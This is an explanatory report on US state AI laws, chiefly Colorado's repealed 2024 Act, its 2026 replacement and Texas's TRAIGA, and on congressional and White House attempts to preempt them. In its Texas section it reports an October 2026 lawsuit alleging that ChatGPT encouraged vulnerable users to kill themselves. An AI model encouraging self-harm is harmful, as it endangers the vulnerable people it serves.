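# State AI laws in the United States and the fight over federal preemption: Colorado, Texas, Congress and the White House

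## Colorado's 2024 AI Act and the law that replaced it

The United States has no general federal law on artificial intelligence (AI), but several states have passed AI laws of their own. Colorado passed the first broad one in May 2024, postponed it once, and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Since 2024, members of Congress and the White House have tried to block or override state AI laws.

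Colorado chose a horizontal AI law, which sets one body of rules for AI across many sectors, such as hiring, lending and housing. Under the alternative, sectoral regulation, each field keeps its own rules, so banking regulators oversee a bank's lending software and health regulators oversee a hospital's software. Both Colorado laws divide duties between developers, who build or substantially modify AI systems, and deployers, who use them to make or support decisions about people. For example, a company that builds résumé-screening software is a developer, and an employer that uses it to screen applicants is a deployer.

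Much of the dispute concerns disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face leads to worse outcomes for a protected group, such as women or a racial minority, whether or not anyone intended it. A minimum height for prison guards is a textbook case because it excludes more women than men. Software that learns from past decisions can have the same effect without anyone planning it.

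The federal side of the fight is about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute, and implied when a court infers it from a conflict between state and federal law. A federal rule can set a floor, which allows stricter state rules, or a ceiling, which displaces them. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states exceed it. Congress set a ceiling in 1978 when it barred states from regulating airline fares.

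### The 2024 Act

Senators introduced the Colorado bill, SB 24-205, on April 10, 2024. Within four weeks it had passed the House 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on May 17.

The Act applied to "high-risk" AI systems. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Colorado Governor Signs Senate Bill 205 Into Law* (2024), a system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision by itself or played a substantial part in one. JD Supra's *Colorado SB 24-205* describes consequential decisions as those with a material, legal or similarly significant effect on whether a person gets something such as a job or health care, or on what terms. The label depended on how a system was used, so the same language model would be high-risk when it ranked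 job applicants but not when it drafted a newsletter.

The act's central requirement was that developers and deployers use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Algorithmic discrimination is unlawful differential treatment of, or impact on, a protected group that results from using an AI system. The "reasonable care" standard comes from negligence law and, on its own, leaves companies unsure how much care is enough. The legislature therefore created a rebuttable presumption, under which a company that completed a list of specified tasks was presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the state could show otherwise.

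For deployers the list was long:

- run a risk-management programme and complete an impact assessment of each high-risk system;
- review each system every year to make sure that it was not causing algorithmic discrimination;
- notify people when a system would be a substantial factor in a decision about them, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal against an adverse decision, with human review "if technically feasible";
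- publish a statement about the systems in use and how the company managed their risks;
- report any algorithmic discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering it.

Developers had to give deployers the documents needed for impact assessments, publish a similar statement, and warn the attorney general and known deployers of discrimination risks within 90 days. Companies that followed a recognized risk-management framework and took steps to find and fix violations had a further defence. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, and violations counted as deceptive trade practices under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act.

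Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that Governor Polis signed the bill "with reservations" and asked industry and others to use the time before its start date to "fine tune" the text. His main legal objection was to the bill's treatment of disparate impact. In a letter quoted in Kiowa County Press' *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*, he wrote that anti-discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, but that this bill departed from that practice by "regulating the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". That somewhat overstates how new the idea was, because American employment law has recognized disparate-impact claims since the 1970s. The bill's new element was a standing duty to look for such effects before anyone complained. Polis also said that AI should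 be regulated at the federal level rather than by a patchwork of state rules.

### Delay and repeal

The 2024 Act's duties were to begin on February 1, 2026. In a special session in August 2025, legislators passed SB25B-004, which moved the date to June 30, 2026, according to a later update to Werner (2024), *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of talks between groups that wanted more consumer protection and companies worried about cost, some of which warned that technology firms would avoid Colorado. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking* traces several of the eventual changes to a working group that Polis had convened. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed the resulting bill, SB 26-189, which repeals and replaces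 the 2024 Act.

The 2024 Act never took effect in practice. Some articles from June 2026 get this wrong. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026), published more than three weeks after the repeal bill became law, told readers that the country's first real AI enforcement deadline was 22 days away. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court had blocked enforcement on April 27, in a lawsuit that the AI company xAI brought and the US Justice Department joined. Attorney General Phil Weiser, who alone could enforce the Act, then confirmed that the state would not do so that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

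The timing of the repeal may explain some of the confusion. The repeal takes effect only on January 1, 2027, along with the new duties, so the old text stayed in the statute book through the second half of 2026 with its June 30 date intact, though the state never applied it.

### What the 2026 law requires

The new statute, *Senate Bill 26-189*, replaces the term "high-risk AI system" with "automated decision-making technology", or ADMT. The new term covers technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce an output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The definition is not limited to machine learning. Calculators, spell-checkers and ordinary spreadsheets are exempt, as are tools that only summarize or organize information for a human reader. A general chatbot is also exempt if nobody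 markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid that use.

Duties apply only when the technology is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision in one of seven domains: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must also affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring candidates or by narrowing the options. Incidental and clerical uses are not covered. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that this is still broader than California's rules on automated decisions, which cover only tools that substantially replace human judgment.

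A deployer must tell people before it uses a covered system on them, though a prominent public notice or link is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the system's part in it, with instructions for getting more information, including the system's name, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data behind the result. The person can then have factual errors in the data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. The person can also ask for human review, which the deployer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training and the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the primary evidence, and may not simply default to the system's output.

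Developers must give deployers documentation that covers intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data, known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. Developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years.

When a covered system contributes to unlawful discrimination, courts divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to their relative responsibility. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the product as the developer intended, documented or marketed it. Contract clauses that shift the cost of a company's own discriminatory conduct onto the other party are void, with an exception for developers whose customers misuse the product. Without this rule, large software vendors would often have the bargaining power to make customers bear such losses.

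Enforcement again belongs to the attorney general alone, and the Act creates no new right for individuals to sue. If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, the company gets a notice and 60 days to do so. Knowing or repeated violators are not entitled to this grace period, which ends for everyone in 2030. The Act sets no penalty amount of its own and relies on the Consumer Protection Act, which in 2024 allowed up to $20,000 per violation. For the first budget year, legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the work, assuming it would need four-tenths of a full-time employee.

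The law also makes allowances for some industries. Lenders can include the new notice in the one that federal credit law already requires. Insurers subject to Colorado's existing rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business, and most of the law applies to hospitals and other health providers only as employers.

The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments, which Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* counts among the most controversial parts of the old law. It also drops the yearly review for discrimination, the public statements and the reports to the attorney general.

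### A hiring tool under both laws

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employer in Denver uses a vendor's tool to screen 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups. The tool passes 60 applicants from group A and 40 from group B, and the employer rejects the rest. Group B's pass rate is two-thirds of group A's (40 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.67). Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths is evidence of disparate impact. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a tool with equal underlying pass rates would produce a gap this wide in fewer than one batch in a hundred. The gap still does not prove a violation, because an employer can defend a test that measures what the job requires.

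| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Before screening | Risk programme and impact assessment; notice to all 200 applicants | Notice to all 200, for which a prominent public posting is enough |
| After the rejections | Correction of data and an appeal for the 100 rejected applicants, with human review if technically feasible | Explanation to each of the 100 within 30 days; on request, correction of data and, where commercially reasonable, human review |
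| The gap between 60 and 40 | Yearly review that should find it; report to the attorney general within 90 days if it is unlawful | No duty to look for it or report it |

Under the 2026 Act, a rejected applicant from group B can learn what the tool did in their own case, but the letter does not show that the tool rejected 60 people in group B and 40 in group A. The employer could work out those totals in a few minutes, but the Act does not require it to.

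The gap is no more lawful than before, because state and federal anti-discrimination law still applies and using an automated tool is no defence. An applicant who suspected a pattern could sue under those laws and demand the employer's records. If the applicant won $100,000 and the court put 70 percent of the fault on the employer and 30 percent on the vendor (these numbers are also invented), the employer's share would be $70,000 and the vendor's $30,000. The prospect of such a suit gives a careful employer a reason to test the tool anyway, but it might also persuade a nervous employer not to test, since the results could be used as evidence against it.

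### The draft rules and the objections to them

The Act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on the explanations and on the rights to correction and review by January 1, 2027, the day the duties start. The first full draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), appeared on August 11 and also covers a separate new law on chatbots. Under the draft, citing credit score and length of employment would be enough to explain a rejection to an applicant, but citing "internal standards" would not. A landlord who charged a bigger deposit because of a risk score would have to disclose the score (82 out of 100 in the draft's example) and the data behind it.

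Business groups have complained most about how little time they have to comply. The American Financial Services Association (2026), which represents consumer lenders, objected in September that the rules would not be final until the fourth quarter, even though both the rules and the statute would bind its members from January 1. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page had listed September 23 as the deadline for a revised draft, but the interim draft is dated October 6. The public hearing took place on October 26, 67 days before the January 1 start date.

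On the day of the hearing, the US Chamber of Commerce filed a detailed letter, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw 2026). The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between final rules and compliance, or failing that a grace period or staged dates, and for a published estimate of compliance costs. The attorney general's department had answered earlier requests of this kind by promising to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw fairly objects that this promise is not binding. But the start date is in the statute, and Crenshaw acknowledges that the department may have no power to extend it. The 60-day period for curing violations also gives some protection to a company that makes an honest mistake in January.

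The Chamber's complaint about vague scope is harder to dismiss. In August the department asked the public to choose between two tests of when a tool counts as regulated. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* explained to employers that the choice would decide whether some of the most common recruiting tools were covered. By October the department had settled on one test, with the Chamber's support, but had kept a presumption. If a decision-maker reviewed a system's output about a person and the decision was consistent with that output, the rules would presume that the system materially influenced the decision. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because the presumption would cover a recruiter who studied every résumé and happened to agree with the tool. It would, but the Act expressly lets the attorney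 general adopt presumptions on this point, and the draft lets a company rebut this one with evidence of independent review, which only the company is likely to have. Without some presumption, any employer could say that its staff would have reached the same answer unaided, and a rejected applicant would have no way to contradict it.

The letter's other objections vary in strength. The draft would make deployers name each source of personal data, down to particular data brokers, schools and former employers, and list within fifteen days every third party that holds relevant data outside the deployer's control. That could be very difficult for a firm with a long chain of suppliers, and the Chamber's request for 45 days seems modest. The Chamber's argument that the statute requires only categories of sources is weaker, since the text lists "types, categories, and sources" separately. Its claim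 that the Act requires only a trained reviewer with power to override omits the parts of the definition about primary evidence and not defaulting to the output.

Consumer groups think the draft is too easy on deployers. In July, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked the department to close loopholes in the Act (EPIC, 2026). At the October hearing, EPIC's counsel, Kara Williams, welcomed the rules as a step forward but testified that many of them would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility", in the words EPIC published afterwards. Rules can narrow some of these loopholes, but they can hardly bring back the old testing duties, because the legislature removed the duty of care on which those duties rested. An applicant in group B's position would need a new statute to benefit from them.

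No announcement of final rules had appeared by early December 2026. The Act does not make the January start conditional on the attorney general finishing the rules in time, although Davis Polk describes it that way. If the rules are late, companies will still have to provide the notices, explanations and reviews from January 1, with only the statute for guidance.

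## Texas's 2025 law and the choices of other states

Texas's first proposal was very similar to Colorado's law. In December 2024 Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, filed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) as *H.B. No. 1709*. The bill required anyone who developed, distributed or deployed a high-risk AI system to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers had to complete a yearly impact assessment, tell people which factors a system would use, explain its role in a decision and hear appeals. Developers had to give each deployer a written report on the system's limits and discrimination risks. Fortune (2025) expected massive implications for AI use in Texas, especially in recruitment.

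The draft went further than Colorado's 2024 Act in some ways, since it counted criminal sentencing, parole and voting among its consequential decisions. But it exempted every small business, and it treated a system as high-risk only if the system's output weighed more than any other factor in the decision.

The bill failed after the change of government in Washington. *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (Driscoll, 2026) attributes this to the Trump administration's attitude to regulation and pressure from industry. A campaign group's account, *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, dates the decline in support among Capriglione's fellow Republicans to February 2025. Capriglione filed a slimmed-down version, HB 149, on March 14. It passed the House 146 to 3 and the Senate 31 to 0, and the House approved the Senate's changes 121 to 17. Governor Greg Abbott signed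 it on June 22, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

| | HB 1709, the draft | HB 149, the law |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care against foreseeable risks | Ban on developing or deploying AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully |
| Assessments and reports | Yearly impact assessments, risk policies, developer reports | None |
| Rights of the person affected | Notice, explanation, appeal | Notice, from government agencies and health providers only |
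| Social scoring | Ban for everyone | Ban for government only |
| Time to fix a violation | 30 days | 60 days |
| Local rules displaced | Those on high-risk AI | Those on any use of AI |

### What the Texas law prohibits

The final text, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, mostly bans AI systems based on their purpose, while the draft would have banned some for their effects or capabilities. The law prohibits developing or deploying AI in a way intended to encourage suicide, violence or crime. It also prohibits building or distributing a system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes, and building or deploying one with the sole intent of infringing constitutional rights. Sole intent is hard to prove against the maker of a general-purpose image generator, who can nearly always point to another purpose. The draft would have banned any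 system capable of producing the prohibited images.

The law forbids anyone to develop or deploy AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class". A disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove that intent. Insurers are exempt where insurance law already covers unfair discrimination, and federally insured banks count as complying if they follow banking law. The ban does not cover unintentional bias, although the Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill cited testimony that unchecked AI may "inadvertently" perpetuate bias.

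Suppose the Denver employer's screening tool, which passes 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, were used in Dallas. The attorney general could not win a case with those figures alone, because they do not show that the employer or the vendor wanted the result. They could still support a case alongside other evidence, such as an email asking the vendor to keep group B's numbers down. An employer who merely knew about the gap and kept the tool might also avoid liability. In a 1979 case about hiring preferences for veterans, the US Supreme Court held that intent means acting because of a harmful effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. If Texas courts adopt that test, knowing about the gap will not be enough to prove intent.

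Driscoll sees a conflict between the disparate-impact sentence and TRAIGA's instruction that courts interpret the law broadly to protect people from foreseeable risks. Courts usually apply a specific rule over a general one, so the employer would probably win that argument. The rejected applicants could still bring claims under federal employment law.

### Agency duties, defences and penalties

Most of the law's affirmative duties fall on government. Agencies must tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system, even if that is obvious, and health providers must tell patients. State agencies must also report their use of AI to the Texas Department of Information Resources. But the law excuses a state agency from any affirmative duty that legislators have not specifically funded for that year.

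The same department runs a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test AI products for up to 36 months while the state suspends certain legal requirements, such as licensing. Participants report each quarter on performance, risks and user feedback. The state cannot waive TRAIGA's own prohibitions for them.

A company can avoid liability if somebody else misused its system, or if it discovered the violation through testing or outside feedback. It gets the same protection for a violation found in an internal review if it substantially complies with a recognized risk-management framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST). The statute presumes that everyone used reasonable care, and the framework matters only for the internal-review defence, although Driscoll tells lawyers that a company earns the presumption by following the NIST framework. The presumption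 looks like a leftover from HB 1709, because the enacted chapter imposes no duty of reasonable care.

The testing defence is an odd fit for a law about intent, because a company usually knows its own intent without testing. But the defence gives employers worried about liability one less reason to avoid testing.

Only the attorney general can sue under TRAIGA, and must first give the company written notice and 60 days to fix the problem. A company that fixes it in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies avoids the suit. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that the company could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for each that it could not. A company that continues a violation can be fined $2,000 to $40,000 a day.

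TRAIGA also overrides every local rule on the use of AI. Dallas could not, for example, copy New York City's requirement that employers commission bias audits of hiring tools. The draft had more state requirements but would have overridden only local rules on high-risk systems.

### Enforcement since January 2026

By June 5, 2026, according to Driscoll, nobody had been sued or penalized under TRAIGA, no sandbox participants had been announced, and the law's advisory council had issued no guidance. No TRAIGA case was publicly known by early December either.

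The law's design partly explains why enforcement has been quiet. TRAIGA lets the attorney general demand documents about an AI system after a consumer complains through a form on the attorney general's website, but the form was not due until September 1, 2026, eight months after the law took effect. The definition of "consumer" also excludes anyone acting in an employment context, so a job applicant rejected by a biased tool might be unable to start an investigation this way, even though the ban on intentional discrimination covers hiring.

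Attorney General Ken Paxton has pursued technology companies under older laws. In September 2024 he settled with Pieces Technologies, a health-care AI company, over claims about the accuracy of its products. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026) describes suits against Netflix, Meta and Discord within two weeks in May 2026, all under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act. That law is generally applicable, meaning it covers AI and other conduct alike.

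In October 2026 Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, again under consumer protection laws (Kite, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). Paxton's office alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, and asked the court to bar minors from using it and to require outside approval of new models. TRAIGA has a section on AI that encourages suicide, but to sue under it Paxton would have had to give 60 days' notice and prove that OpenAI intended ChatGPT to do this.

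Leaving enforcement to one elected official has its own risks. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, points out that Elon Musk, whose company makes a rival chatbot, was funding Paxton's campaign for the US Senate. Klibanoff adds that Texas had taken no action over sexual deepfakes made with that chatbot.

Texas may restore part of the draft. A new bill, HB 914, would require businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with AI, according to 600 ESPN El Paso's *Texas Wants Businesses to Tell You When You're Talking to AI*.

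### Virginia, Connecticut, Illinois and California

Virginia's legislature passed a bill closer to Colorado's first law. HB 2094 would have required developers to disclose the risks and limits of AI used in consequential decisions, and deployers to have a risk-management plan or a recognized framework, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24, 2025. His *Governor's Veto* calls the bill's framework "burdensome" and argues that the state already had safeguards for its own use of AI. Youngkin worried most about small companies, though observers considered the bill friendlier to business than Colorado's Act, according to Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting "algorithmic discrimination"* (2025). The House let the veto stand on April 2.

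Connecticut's Senate passed broad AI bills in 2024 and 2025, but neither became law. Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, threatened to veto the 2025 version, according to Ogletree Deakins. In 2026 he signed a different bill, SB 5 (on May 27, according to Proskauer). According to Ropes & Gray (2026), it sets separate rules for employment tools, consumer chatbots, developers of the most advanced models, labels for AI-generated content, and online platforms that minors use.

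The employment part centres on disclosure. It requires no risk assessments and does not mention "algorithmic discrimination" (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026). It applies to systems that employers deploy from October 1, 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules. According to Shipman & Goodwin, the attorney general may give employers 60 days to cure violations that occur before the end of 2027, so this option covers only the first three months of the new duties. The law also bars employers from using an AI tool's involvement as a defence to a discrimination claim.

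Illinois's HB 3773 amends the state's existing civil rights law, the Human Rights Act. According to AI Law Tracker, it took effect on January 1, 2026, the same day as TRAIGA. It covers only employment, but it bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, whatever the employer intended. It also requires employers to give notice that they are using AI. The 60-to-40 gap that is insufficient to prove a violation in Texas would be relevant evidence of one in Illinois, and the rejected applicants could bring their own complaints.

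California regulates automated decisions through its privacy law. From January 1, 2027, when Colorado's new duties also start, businesses covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act must notify people before using automated technology for significant decisions in fields such as hiring, lending and housing. They must also explain the technology's logic on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. The rules cover only tools that substantially replace human judgment. They would apply if the employer in the example rejected 100 people without anyone reading their applications, but not if a recruiter with authority to decide had properly considered each one.

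### The argument over horizontal and sectoral rules

Supporters of horizontal laws worry about gaps between sectors. If a vendor sold the same scoring model to employers and landlords, for example, Illinois's amendment would apply only to the employers. Federal fair-housing law would still forbid the landlords to discriminate, so the gap concerns notice and explanation more than discrimination. Those duties vary widely by field. Federal credit law entitles a rejected borrower to reasons, but federal employment law gives a rejected job applicant no such general right.

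Sectoral regulation reaches developers less easily than employers, because employment law mainly binds employers and the vendor may never deal with applicants. Existing law can still sometimes reach the vendor. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant's discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which makes hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. But this took litigation, and the ruling did not settle the liability of vendors who play a smaller part in screening. Legislators can also put duties on developers within a single field. DCI Consulting's *Connecticut's New AI Law* advises employers in that state to confirm in their vendor contracts what developers must disclose. These options weaken the argument that regulating developers requires a horizontal law.

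Business groups reply that much of this conduct is already illegal. In a letter urging Youngkin to veto the Virginia bill, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) argued that states should add new rules only where existing laws fall short. Paxton's cases are good evidence that old laws can reach AI companies. However, they concern deception, privacy and children's safety, and none shows that a state can find a biased hiring tool when applicants see only their own results. They also rest on a consumer protection law that applies across sectors, so they support using existing law more than sector-by-sector rules.

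The evidence on cost is limited. The National Law Review's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) puts compliance costs for AI developers under the Virginia bill at nearly $30 million. The average would be $10,000 if 3,000 developers shared that cost and $300,000 if 100 did. In a letter written a month before the veto, the Chamber complained that nobody had properly analysed what the bill would cost smaller businesses. Legislators could protect small firms by exempting them, as HB 1709 did.

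Whether a law is horizontal is a poor guide to how much it protects people. TRAIGA is horizontal because its ban on discrimination applies across most sectors, but it would protect the applicants in group B less than Illinois's employment-only rule would. The Illinois rule covers discriminatory effects, while TRAIGA requires intent. No state has yet put a broad law with testing duties into operation, so nobody has measured how much discrimination such duties would prevent or what they would cost.

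## Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws

In May 2025, a year after Colorado passed its first AI Act, House Republicans made the first serious attempt to override state AI laws. They added a moratorium, a ban on enforcing such laws for a fixed period, to the large tax and budget bill that President Trump wanted by July 4. The House approved the bill 215 to 214 on May 22.

### The 2025 moratorium

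The moratorium would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that helped companies deploy AI, criminal penalties, and generally applicable laws. A state could still have sued an employer under its ordinary civil rights law for discriminating through software, but could not have required the employer to tell applicants about the software. The moratorium set no national standards to replace the laws it would have blocked.

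In the Senate, Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. The Byrd rule excludes provisions from such bills if their effect on the budget is merely incidental to a policy aim, and a plain ban on enforcing state AI laws would probably have violated it. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to federal money.

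The money belonged to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. Under Cruz's version, states that wanted BEAD money would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted a funding condition but asked Cruz to make clear that it applied only to $500 million in new money. Split evenly among 50 states, that is $10 million each, so a state that wanted to keep enforcing its AI laws could have turned the money down. Democrats argued that the revised wording still put the older funds at risk.

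Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, objected that the ban would block state laws protecting children online and musicians' voices and likenesses. On June 29 Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year ban that exempted laws on those subjects. Exempt laws still could not place an undue or disproportionate burden on AI, and critics expected companies to use that condition against child-safety laws. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate adopted the amendment on July 1, 99 to 1.

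The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption in general. The vote is better evidence of opposition to blocking state laws without setting federal rules. After the compromise collapsed, supporters of the moratorium had little to gain from voting to keep it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Blackburn later called for "one federal rulebook for AI", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A summary from her office shows that this rulebook would preempt state rules on how frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, manage catastrophic risk.

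### The defence bill, the White House framework and the June draft

Supporters next turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. In November 2025 House Majority Leader Steve Scalise explored adding preemption to it, and Trump publicly urged Congress to act. Members of both parties resisted, and the final text in December left preemption out. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that month. The current defence bill may not contain a preemption clause either. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) mentions none in its survey of the preemption fight in late November 2026, though this is weak evidence.

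On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework had no legal force, and an ordinary bill would need Democratic votes in the Senate. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democratic partner in the House. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed to work with him after the AI company Anthropic announced a model with unprecedented hacking abilities in April. In June the two released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text published for comment before it is introduced as a bill.

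The draft offered federal safety rules in exchange for preemption. Large frontier developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model, as quoted by Bullock. It defined development as what a developer does before releasing a model, such as setting training objectives, training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

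According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would replace California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which cover frontier developers, with similar federal rules. California would also lose AB 2013, which makes developers of every size publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which requires watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video. The draft included only voluntary standards for watermarks. State laws on the use of AI after release would remain in force, along with civil rights, privacy and product liability law.

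Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, would accept replacing state frontier laws with equivalent federal ones, but doubts that courts would read the clause as covering only those laws. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have no firm precedent to follow. The list from Trahan's office supports this doubt, because it includes rules on training data and watermarks, which go well beyond catastrophic risk.

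### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent it to two committees the same day.

The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer of such models counts as "large" if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The biggest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also need continuing assessments by a federally licensed organization. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk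 as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the preemption clause. States could not adopt or enforce any law imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of information about catastrophic risks;
- audits and other outside checks on how developers manage those risks;
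- reporting of safety and security incidents.

The section leaves states free to apply general laws that do not target AI developers, to regulate deployers and users, to protect minors, and to set rules for their own governments' use of AI. Unlike the June draft's clause, it has no expiry date. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules, but a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause their lawsuits.

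The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean duties that states create after the Act passes, which would leave Illinois's existing audit requirement in place, or any duty beyond the federal ones, which would override it. The sponsors' stated aim of a single national standard favours the second reading, since three existing state laws would otherwise remain in force beside the federal one. But courts start from the words of a statute, and Congress could have written "any" instead of "new", which favours the first reading.

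The bill may also leave a gap for smaller developers, because its federal duties apply only above the thresholds, while Section 9 shields anyone who builds or owns an AI model. This may not matter for audits and risk disclosure, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers only frontier models. But for incident reporting, Section 9 refers to incidents involving "an AI model" of any kind. A state might therefore be unable to make a smaller developer report the theft of its model, even though no federal rule would require a report either. The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so the gap could widen if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

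The table shows how three proposals would affect different kinds of state rules. The moratorium column is based on the House text. Under the Senate's version, a state could have kept its rules by refusing the money.

| State rule | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's notice to rejected applicants | Blocked for ten years | Stands, because it regulates use | Stands, because it binds deployers |
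| Texas's ban on intentional discrimination | Probably blocked, because it applies only to AI | Stands for deployers; unclear for developers | Stands, because discrimination is not a covered area |
| Audit duty on frontier developers | Blocked for ten years | Blocked for three years | New duties blocked; unclear for Illinois's existing one |

The moratorium's effect on the Texas law would have been awkward for Cruz, since Governor Abbott had signed the law only nine days before the Senate vote. It is unclear whether all of the Texas law would survive under the June draft, because its ban covers building a discriminatory system as well as using one. It is also unclear whether Colorado's rule that developers document their training data for deployers would survive.

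In a little over a year, proposals in Congress had narrowed from overriding nearly every state AI law to overriding a few duties on developers of the most advanced models. The FRONTIER Act would have left in place the hiring and lending rules that started the fight in Colorado.

### From a ceiling to a floor

Trahan went further on November 19, 2026, with a revised FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast reports that, according to a summary, the revision replaces the July clause with "floor preemption", which would let state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal one. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revision. The effect of floor preemption will depend on how the final text defines "more protective". For example, if federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and a state gave them 24 (invented figures), the state rule would plainly be stricter, but two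 audit rules that examine different things would be much harder to rank.

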